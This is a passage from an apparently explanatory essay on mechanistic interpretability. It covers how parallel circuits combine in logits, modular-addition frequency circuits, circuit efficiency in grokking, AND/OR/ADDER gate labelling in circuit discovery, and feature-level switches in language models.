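Taking logarithms gives a combined logit of ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₀, where ℓ₀ is the prior logit. With n circuits, the combined logit is the sum of their logits minus n − 1 times the prior logit. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so training pushes a network toward computing this sum correctly.

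If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, o₀ is 1 and the logits add. Two circuits that each give odds of 100:1 together give 10,000:1, so the error rate is about 1 in 10,000. A third such circuit lowers the error rate to about 1 in 1,000,000.

Adding the circuits' logits gives the wrong odds when the priors are uneven. Suppose that only one animal in ten is a cat, so the prior odds are 1:9, and that two circuits each give odds of 1:1. Each circuit's evidence has raised the odds ninefold, so the correct result is 1 × 1 ÷ (1/9), or 9:1. Adding the two logits gives 1:1, because it counts the rarity of cats twice. A network can fix this with a constant bias, or with circuits that output only the change from the prior.

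Duplicated evidence causes a worse problem. If the second circuit is a copy of the first, their summed logits still give odds of 10,000:1, but the evidence supports only 100:1. The model would be wrong about a hundred times as often as its probabilities imply. Training can correct this by halving both logits, so that each copy contributes 10:1. The combined odds are then the correct 100:1, although neither contribution is well calibrated by itself.

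The interaction term, measured in logits, is zero for both the independent circuits and the copies. A zero term shows that the network adds the two contributions, which may or may not carry independent evidence.

### Removing a circuit and removing a memory

If three independent circuits each provide 100:1 evidence for the correct answer, removing one raises the error rate a hundredfold on every input. If a model has instead memorised the answers to 1,000 questions separately, deleting one answer lowers accuracy on those questions by 0.1 percentage points and does not affect the other 999 answers.

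Removing one of the three circuits lowers accuracy from 99.9999% to 99.99%, a smaller drop than deleting a single memory causes, even though losing the circuit is more important. An experimenter who measures only accuracy could easily overlook this loss, but it is easy to see in the log-odds, which fall from 13.8 to 9.2.

Parallel circuits might also let engineers change how a model generalises. The forum post *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* considers a network that has learned two ways of extending its training examples to new cases. If each way uses a somewhat independent circuit, an engineer might find and separate the circuits instead of correcting bad behaviour one example at a time.

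### Modular addition

Researchers understand parallel circuits best in modular addition, where the answer, (a + b) mod p, is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers with p = 113. It grokked after about 10,000 passes through the data, and then answered almost all the other pairs correctly.

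The trained network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/p, for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. For each frequency it combines the angles of a and b, then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This cosine is 1 at the right answer and lower everywhere else, but with p = 113, the highest score for a wrong answer is 0.998 at any single frequency. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and each frequency gives its highest wrong scores to different answers.

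The effect is easier to see with p = 7, which has only three distinct frequencies. The table shows each candidate's score by its distance from the right answer, in either direction.

| | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

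Under any one frequency, the right answer leads its closest rival by 0.38. Under all three, it leads by 3.5, about nine times as much, because a close rival under one frequency scores much lower under another. The leads over any fixed rival add up. For the candidate one step away, they are 0.38, 1.22 and 1.90, which sum to 3.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the same cancellation occurs for every p. Averaged over all frequencies, including zero, the waves give exactly 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. A few shared waves can therefore replace a table of p² separate sums.

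In Nanda and colleagues' network, the frequencies separate well. A single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, and each frequency's neurons affect the logits only through waves of that frequency. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The circuits still share an embedding matrix and a residual stream, so they separate cleanly in the neurons and logits but not in the whole network.

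Modular subtraction can divide less neatly into separate circuits than modular addition, a closely related task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found "dependent frequencies" in subtraction but none in addition. These aren't among the key frequencies, but removing them makes predictions from the key frequencies worse.

### How many frequencies, and how many neurons

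In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy increases with the number of frequencies. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo p = 31, which has 15 frequencies. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights and kept or removed the strongest ones.

| Number of strongest frequencies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
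|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only these kept | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Accuracy with these removed | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% |

The four strongest frequencies alone reach 57% accuracy and the other eleven alone reach 44%, so neither group is enough by itself. These figures don't show how much each group contributed to any given answer, because accuracy depends only on which candidate ranks first. Although they sum to about 100%, they therefore can't establish that each group handles its own share of the inputs.

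Sager and colleagues also showed that the same algorithm can occupy very different numbers of neurons. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger learning signals than others, and the first layer ended up with the equivalent of about 154 equally active neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron a signal of the same size, that number rose to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but the network still used the periodic computation. Defining circuits as sets of neurons would therefore give two very different circuits for one algorithm.

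The cosine formula explained only part of the variation in the logits: 57% after ordinary training and 42% after training with equalised signals. Yet the fitted formula alone classified every test pair correctly. The remaining variation was only weakly consistent between networks that started from different random weights, so Sager and colleagues saw little evidence of a second shared computation.

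### The clock and the pizza

Researchers agree less about what happens inside each frequency's circuit. In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network multiplies sines and cosines of the two inputs, which amounts to adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and described an alternative, the pizza algorithm, in transformers with constant attention, using p = 59.

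The pizza algorithm places both numbers on a circle and uses their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs sum to 4, since 16 and 4 are the same hour, and both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, although the first pair sums to 12 and the second to 2.

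The failure is visible in the score for candidate c, which is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides. This is reasonable from a Bayesian point of view, because a source with no information about the answer should leave the logits unchanged.

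When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the embedding of a trained pizza network, it answered 32.8% of inputs correctly. Part of the reason is that the nearest wrong answers score 0.994 times as much as the right one, so a small error can change the network's answer. Accuracy was even lower when a and b were on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and it dropped to zero at certain differences between them.

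With three circles, of frequencies 17, 3 and 44, accuracy rose to 91.4%. Numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, because each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order. For two numbers that differ by 10, the formula gives midpoint distances of 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13, so the first circle has to supply almost the whole answer. Pairs like this may explain the remaining mistakes.

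Each circle also had a companion that placed the numbers at twice the frequency, and with all six the network reached 100%. The companion's score is

−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The companion helps most with the opposite pairs, on which the main circle fails. When a and b are equal, however, the companion's first factor is −1, so it lowers the score of the right answer. If the network adds the companion with a weight of 0.42, the combined first factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, whereas the main circle's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The companion makes sense as a correction to the main circle but would be a poor predictor by itself. The contributions of two circuits can thus add perfectly in the logits even when one of the circuits has no separate function.

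Researchers disagree about how much the companions matter. Zhong and colleagues judged them insignificant because they achieved only 16.7% accuracy without the main circles. But accuracy without the main circles is a weak test of whether the companions correct the main circles' output. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues argue that the doubled frequencies matter more, because they make up for the missing signal on opposite pairs. This would explain why the logits of supposed pizza models look more like the clock's than the pizza formula predicts.

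In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that the clock and the pizza are different circuits. In hundreds of trained networks, they found that first-layer neurons were arranged in nearly the same way whether attention was ordinary or constant. Even the clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published contained the pizza's disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Networks that received the two inputs side by side, instead of as a sum of embeddings, formed a doughnut-shaped representation that responded about equally to all pairs. This fits the results of Sager and colleagues, whose networks also received their inputs side by side and showed no sign of the pizza pattern.

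The dispute does not affect the addition across frequencies, so researchers are more certain of how these circuits combine than of what each one computes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both kinds of transformer and found that neurons cluster by frequency and that each cluster contributes to the logits.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

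The outputs of the neurons within one frequency's circuit also add together. Yip and colleagues treat this sum as an estimate of the area under a curve. Each neuron responds most strongly at a different angle, called its phase, and supplies one narrow rectangle. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral equal to the cosine that the network needs. Yip and colleagues confirmed this explanation in 150 further transformers.

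In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which errors cancel in such a sum. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. Each neuron's output contains the useful cosine and two unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase. The phases within each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel when the outputs are added.

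*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same even spread in a more general version of the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result, that when neurons have random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Another error survives because all the neurons share it. He and colleagues analysed a version of the network that squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. There, the useful cosine comes multiplied by cos²(πk(a − b)/p). With θ = 2πk/p, the product expands to

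½ cos θ(a + b − c) + ¼ cos θ(2a − c) + ¼ cos θ(2b − c).

Summing this over all frequencies gives a peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the true peak is at 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10. Adding neurons or frequencies cannot remove the false peaks, because every circuit has the same bias. The network still answers correctly because the true peak is higher, and scaling up all the logits makes its lead as large as necessary. As with the copied circuit, the errors remain because addition cancels only those that differ between circuits.

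### Recalling facts and adding ordinary numbers

Language models seem to recall facts in a similar way. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined factual recall on a small dataset and found several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up. No single mechanism is enough on its own, but their sum favours the correct answer and is considerably more robust than any one of them. The paper calls this the additive motif and predicts that it will appear in other tasks.

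In a simplified example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" using two mechanisms. One adds 3 to the logit of everything associated with the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy", and the other adds 3 to the logit of every country. "Italy" then gains 6, while "Rome" and "France" gain 3 each. If all three started level, "Italy" is now about 20 times as probable as either of the others. Neither mechanism singles out Italy, so neither recalls the fact on its own.

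A standard circuit search could easily miss half of this. Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre would not reveal the mechanism that promotes countries, because that mechanism is active in both prompts. More generally, *Summing Up the Facts* widened the scope of its analysis and so found mechanisms that earlier work on factual recall had overlooked.

A model can also combine incomplete rules to do ordinary arithmetic. For 36 + 59, one rule might raise the logits of all answers from 88 to 97, and another those of all answers ending in 5. Only 95 is raised by both. Lindsey and colleagues found roughly this division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one pathway estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit, which is modular addition with p = 10. In the example, the rules only add to the logits, but the model picks the answer with the largest logit, so the outcome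 resembles a search for an answer that satisfies both rules.

### The bucket of circuits

If a network's circuits add, one can model the network as a collection of circuits and ask which ones it will contain. Each circuit has a complexity, c, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify it, or more precisely the negative logarithm of the chance that random parameters would implement it. Each circuit also has a log-error value, e, the amount by which it lowers the logarithm of the error. The effects of independent circuits on the error multiply, so their values of e add. The model assumes that complexities also add. A circuit's efficiency is e/c.

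Adding noise to the weights makes complex circuits hard to maintain. If noise level T imposes a penalty of T per unit of complexity, the best set of circuits maximises the sum of e − Tc. A circuit belongs in that set only if its efficiency, e/c, is greater than T. As the noise increases, the least efficient circuits should disappear first.

Training should follow a different order, because it tends to find simple circuits early even if they are inefficient. Suppose circuit A has c = 10 and e = 2, for an efficiency of 0.2, and circuit B has c = 40 and e = 20, for an efficiency of 0.5. Training would probably find A first because it is simpler, and noise would also remove A first because it is less efficient.

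Modular addition provides a test. A memorised pair is simple but helps with only one of the p² inputs, so its average benefit is about 1/p². A frequency circuit needs on the order of p numbers but helps with every input. Ignoring constant factors, the efficiencies are 1/p² and 1/p, so with p = 113 the frequency circuit is about a hundred times as efficient. The memorised pairs should therefore appear first in training and disappear first under noise. Informal experiments with such networks gave this order, and the measured efficiencies were close to the predicted ones. In Nanda and colleagues' training run, memorisation also came first. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, and the frequency circuits formed over the next 8,000.

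Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, define efficiency differently. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters, and weight decay favours such circuits. They reasoned that a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has more to store, while a generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size.

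Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions that followed from this. When they took a network that had already generalised and trained it further on a dataset well below the critical size, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, some networks improved late in training but only partially, in one case to 83% test accuracy. These results are good evidence that memorising and generalising circuits compete within one network. They provide less evidence about the bucket model, which measures efficiency differently.

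The bucket model also can't describe sequential circuits, because a circuit that depends on another's output has no log-error value of its own. It treats circuits as either present or absent, although they form gradually. It suggests that a network should learn generalising circuits one at a time, but in modular addition they all form at about the same time. If two circuits share an embedding, adding their complexities counts the shared part twice. Most fundamentally, the model assumes that a network divides into circuits.

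The theory behind the noise experiments is also uncertain. The experiments rely on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions Bayesian learning favours. A later forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that the theory's predictions are sometimes wrong by more than a constant factor, for example when a network is trained on modular addition with a squared-error loss.

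## Parallel circuits joined by AND, by OR or by a switch

The frequency circuits in modular addition each add a score, and each score has the same effect whatever the others do. Many parallel circuits combine in more complicated ways. A component may respond only when all the circuits that feed it are active, or equally well when any one of them is, and a third circuit may control which of two others has any effect. Programs handle these cases with logical operators and if-statements, and researchers have looked for equivalents in trained networks. They use "AND" and "OR" both for how a component responds to its inputs and for which outputs a set of circuits permits, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

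### Gates between components

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the edges of a circuit by how they combine at the component that receives them. A sending component counts as on if it has its clean activation and off if it has a corrupted one. At an AND gate, the receiver is on only if every sender is on. At an OR gate, the receiver is on if at least one sender is on. At an ADDER gate, each sender makes its own contribution to the receiver.

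The example circuit contains all three gates: A1 AND A2 = B1, A3 OR A4 = B2, and B1 + B2 = C. Noising starts with everything on, where C is 2, and turns off one edge at a time. Denoising starts with everything off, where C is 0, and turns on one edge at a time.

| Edge | Noising: fall in C | Denoising: rise in C | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → B1 | 1 | 0 | AND |
| A2 → B1 | 1 | 0 | AND |
| A3 → B2 | 0 | 1 | OR |
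| A4 → B2 | 0 | 1 | OR |
| B1 → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |
| B2 → C | 1 | 1 | ADDER |

Noising misses the OR gate because A4 keeps B2 on when A3 is off. Denoising misses the AND gate because turning on A1 does nothing while A2 is off. Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. Running both takes about twice as much computation as running one. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would instead take about 528 million experiments.

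Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, and they fail on OR gates in different ways. ACDC, a greedy search, goes through the edges in order and discards each one that seems unimportant. It turns off A3, detects no change in C and leaves A3 off. Turning off A4 now changes C, so ACDC keeps A4. If it tested A4 first, it would keep A3 instead. EAP estimates each edge's effect while all the others stay clean, so it finds neither. EdgePruning, which learns how strongly to keep each edge, retains one of the two to keep the circuit faithful and drops the other to keep it small. Which one it retains depends on the random values it starts from.

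For a gate connected directly to the output, the smallest faithful set contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal disables the gate contains all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. This removal rule applies to each gate separately. Cutting the two edges into C is enough to bring the whole example circuit to 0, so a researcher can't tell from the damage whether they have found the earlier gates.

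### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues checked their labels on the indirect-object task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one at AND gates, and much more at ADDER gates. At OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. This OR result is weak evidence for the labels, because edges were labelled OR partly for having little effect when removed alone. The AND result is more informative, because the labelling procedure never tested two removals together.

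They also ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 90 edges with EdgePruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. This order is expected if the variation comes from arbitrary choices at OR gates, because EAP finds no OR edges and so involves no such choices. But some of EdgePruning's improvement may arise because its combined version averages the results of two separate optimisations, which reduces random variation regardless of the gate types.

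The type of gate also seemed to depend on the heads' roles. On the indirect-object task, OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, so these edges look interchangeable. AND gates usually joined edges from heads with different roles. One name mover, for instance, needed input from both an S-inhibition head and an induction head. Chen and colleagues also report induction heads that need both previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads. That pairing is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads supply the same information by separate routes. These patterns come from one method, ACDC, on one task, so they are suggestive at best.

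ADDER gates contributed most to the output on all three tasks that Chen and colleagues tried, and they tended to span the most layers. This may partly be a selection effect, because an edge is labeled ADDER only if it has a large effect under both procedures. The proportions also depended on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges. The counts therefore don't measure how much of GPT-2 small consists of each kind of gate.

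### How firm the labels are

Real components have graded outputs, so a receiver can fall between an ADDER gate and an AND gate. For example, a receiver that computes ReLU(a + b − 0.5) outputs 0 with neither input, 0.5 with either one and 1.5 with both. Its interaction term is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, halfway between the ADDER gate's 0 and the AND gate's 1. Noising an input changes the output by 1, and denoising it changes the output by 0.5. If the threshold for detecting a change in output is 0.4, both procedures find the edge, and it counts as ADDER. If the threshold is 0.7, only noising finds it, and the same edge counts as AND. For ReLU(a + b − t) with t between 0 and 1, the interaction term is t, so cases vary continuously between the two gates.

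Language models show graded interactions of this kind. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of the internal vectors that carry an instruction, found that the effect of patching two layers at once was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore make the circuits about equal in size, which gave acceptable results on their own measure of such errors. But if two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, each has as many edges missing from the other, so the method must find equal numbers of AND and OR edges, whatever the network contains.

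Inhibition doesn't fit any of the three gates. Chen and colleagues write that any circuit is a combination of them, but turning on a sender in such a combination can never turn a receiver off. Suppose B is on only when A1 is on and A2 is off, and both senders are on in the clean run. Noising finds only A2, because turning it off turns B on, and denoising finds only A1. The scheme would label A2 an AND edge and A1 an OR edge, although they are two inputs to one operation. The interaction term doesn't identify inhibition either, because it is −1, the same as for an OR gate. Allowing negative shares in an ADDER gate would cover components that subtract from a total, but not those that completely block another's effect. This is a serious gap for the indirect-object circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work by reducing attention to the wrong name.

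The choice of corrupted sentence also affects the labels. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by their noising effects and by their denoising effects, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 with unrelated names. Because AND and OR labels come from disagreements between the two procedures, a larger change to the sentence can produce more of these labels in the same network.

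Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat AND and OR as two patterns in a continuous range of interactions. They found a negative interaction for one name mover, as at an OR gate, and a positive one for an S-inhibition head, as at an AND gate. Each measurement covers a head's interaction with everything that bypasses it, so it doesn't show which other components are responsible. By contrast, of 129 programs that other researchers had compiled into transformers by hand-written rules, rather than trained, 99 had practically no interactions of this kind.

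Researchers still use gate labels to decide what to edit. *CLUE* (2025), a method for making a model forget chosen material, treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit it tries to disable and as AND gates in the circuit it tries to preserve. Both choices are cautious, because disabling an OR gate requires removing every edge and preserving an AND gate requires keeping every edge. The label therefore depends on the purpose of the edit as well as on the network. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) avoid fixed gates and learn which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together. Their method gave better circuits when it began with large sets than when it scored heads only one at a time. However, its default version barely beat exact patching of single heads, with an average necessity score of 0.65 against 0.64.

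### Rules and contexts

AND and OR can also describe which outputs circuits permit. Some circuits in a language model act as rules joined by AND, so an acceptable next word must satisfy all of them, for example by fitting both the grammar of the sentence and the topic. Other circuits each handle one context, such as English or French text, and are joined by OR, because the output needs to suit only one of those contexts. Adding a rule shrinks the set of acceptable texts, while adding a context enlarges it. A model that loses a rule makes one kind of mistake in every context, but a model that loses a context fails only in that context. A memorised sentence is an extreme case, a context that covers a single input.

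Adding logits is a good way to enforce several rules at once. Say a sentence begins "She stroked the purring", and the only candidates for the next word are "cat", "carpet", "meowed" and "quickly", each with a starting logit of 0. One circuit subtracts 5 from the logit of every word that isn't a noun, and another subtracts 5 from every word unrelated to cats. "Cat" stays at 0, "carpet" and "meowed" fall to −5, and "quickly" falls to −10, which gives "cat" a probability of about 99%. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so a word is likely only if neither circuit penalizes it. The two circuits therefore act as an AND on the permitted outputs, although in Chen and colleagues' terms they form an ADDER gate, because their interaction term in logits is 0.

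Contexts need a different calculation. If the text might be in English or French, the correct probability of a word is an average, weighted by how likely each language is:

P(word) = P(English) × P(word | English) + P(French) × P(word | French).

A sum of logits can still act as OR in one special case. Suppose an English circuit and a Russian circuit each score whole texts. Suppose also that each gives a fixed score of −46 to any text containing a letter outside its alphabet. (A logit of −46 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 10²⁰.) A score of 0 means well-formed text.

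| Text | English circuit | Russian circuit | Sum | Sum + 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good English | 0 | −46 | −46 | 0 |
| Good Russian | −46 | 0 | −46 | 0 |
| Garbled English | −20 | −46 | −66 | −20 |
| Both alphabets | −46 | −46 | −92 | −46 |

Every text in a single alphabet gets −46 from the circuit for the other language, so this penalty cancels. The two circuits together then act as an OR that accepts good text in either language and rejects mixtures. This works because each circuit gives the same score to every text in the other alphabet, so it doesn't affect which of those texts is most likely.

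English and French share an alphabet and some words, so the trick fails for them. Suppose the next word must be "the", "le" or "on", which is a preposition in English and a pronoun in French. The English circuit gives these words probabilities of 89%, 1% and 10%, and the French circuit gives 1%, 89% and 10%. If the languages are equally likely, the correct probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%. Summing the logits gives 32%, 32% and 36%, so "on" becomes the most likely word because neither circuit gives it a very low probability. A model that handles both languages needs some way to reduce the influence of the wrong language's circuit.

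### Exact AND and OR for logits

Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Activation Functions*, worked out what a unit should compute if its inputs are the logits x and y of two independent events. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a logit into a probability, the chance that both events occur is σ(x)σ(y). The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − σ(−x)σ(−y). Converting a probability p back into a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), gives exact AND and OR operators. (Combining evidence is a different problem, because there both logits concern the same event.)

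The exact operators are slow to compute, so Lowe and colleagues approximate them. Their AND adds the logits if both are negative and otherwise takes the smaller one. Their OR adds the logits if both are positive and otherwise takes the larger one.

| x | y | Sum | Exact AND | Approximate AND | Exact OR | Approximate OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.3 | 3 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3.1 | −3 | 3.1 | 3 |
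| −3 | −3 | −6 | −6.1 | −6 | −2.3 | −3 |

Adding the circuits' outputs approximates AND when both events are unlikely and OR when both are likely. When one is likely and the other isn't, the sum of 0 is wrong for both operators, so this is mainly where a network needs a nonlinear step.

For inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, an ordinary unit with two weights of 1 can compute either AND or OR, depending on its bias. A bias of −1.5 makes its output positive only if both inputs are on, and a bias of −0.5 makes it positive if either is on. But the AND version fails once inputs can take other values, because a single input of 2 makes its output positive. So whether a component acts as AND or as OR can depend on how strongly its inputs are active, as well as on its weights and bias.

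### Two paths to 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced both of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition rules, for size and for the last digit, feature by feature. For 36 + 59, the size path runs from a feature for adding something near 57, through a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, to a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit path runs through a feature that acts as a lookup table entry for 6 plus 9 and ends at a feature for sums ending in 5. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but the two paths together still give 95, because any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

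An idealised version shows how much a gate label can depend on the scale of measurement. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible values. Suppose the size path narrows these to 10 candidates and the last-digit path narrows them to 20, with only one number on both lists. Suppose also that the model gives equal probability to each remaining candidate.

| Working paths | Chance of the right answer | Natural logarithm |
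|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Size only | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Last digit only | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Neither | 0.005 | −5.29 |
| Interaction term | 0.855 | 0.01 |

The two paths form an almost perfect AND gate when measured by accuracy, but an almost perfect ADDER gate when measured by log probability.

Other parts of the model can reuse the last-digit path. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence of a stable interface, since the same feature supplies a last digit in settings that have little in common.

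The result of a lookup doesn't always belong in the output. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer 9, but they also feed the computation of 27. Other features represent the type of expression and steer the model towards the circuits that use 9 as an intermediate step. These features act as a switch because they affect what happens to a number that another circuit has computed, without contributing a number of their own.

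### Switches over shared circuits

The clearest case of language selection comes from prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses largely the same features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite in all three languages, and a separate group of features for the language of the text. Lindsey and colleagues changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the right language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

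The model therefore computes the meaning once and selects a language for the output, instead of choosing between complete English, French and Chinese circuits, so it doesn't have to store the same knowledge three times. The separation of meaning from language is imperfect, because English is the default and the shared features promote English words more strongly. The synonym replacement also required six times the features' normal activation.

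A single neuron can sometimes operate such a switch. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes a neuron that changed a model's output from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested when researchers raised its activation by the right amount. Another neuron changed addition into multiplication, so that the model answered 3 + 4 with 12, the correct product. If the neuron had only disrupted addition, the model would have given some other wrong answer. These experiments show that one neuron can redirect working circuits, but not that the neuron alone normally determines which circuit the model uses.

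Some switches control whether a circuit runs. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied one in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some features were active almost only on players, films, songs and cities that the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on those it couldn't. The features for unknown entities reduced the attention of later heads that normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, which partly blocked the recall circuit's input.

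In the smaller chat model, strengthening the unknown-entity feature led to refusals on nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, so chat training seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the residual stream's own, and such large changes may have effects that the feature doesn't have at its normal strength.

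Lindsey and colleagues found a related switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default in conversations with a user, and features for familiar names inhibit them. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, it named a sport at random. The switch can also fail without intervention. The model wrongly attributed a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The familiarity features were weakly active, so recognising his name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. The switch depends on familiarity, which makes it likely that the recall circuit will succeed but doesn't guarantee it.

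*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same arrangement on a larger scale in a model's ability to detect that researchers have altered its activations. Many features in earlier layers suppress a few gate features in later layers, and ablating the earlier features makes the gates more active. The pattern was much weaker before post-training. *Test, then Route* (2026) studies switches that the prompt defines as if-else rules. Its experiments patch in activations from prompts where the condition and the answer word disagree, to separate layers that hold the result of the test from layers that hold the chosen answer.

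The most detailed account of a switch is Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). They gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and asked for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety attention heads attend to earlier sentences of the same class and copy their labels. These reader heads mostly stay inactive until some label has occurred twice. The model chose the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 60% to 80% of the time with two.

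The switch works through the softmax that divides up a head's attention. Attention weights must sum to 1, and heads with nothing to read put most of theirs on the first token of the prompt, known as the attention sink. If M, O and S are the unnormalised weights of the matching labels, all other positions and the sink, the matching labels receive a share of

M / (M + O + S).

With M = 2, O = 2 and S = 36, that share is 5%. Lowering the sink's attention score by 3 divides S by about 20, which raises the share to 34%. The ratio of M to O stays the same, so the switch controls how much the head reads without changing the relative weights of what it reads.

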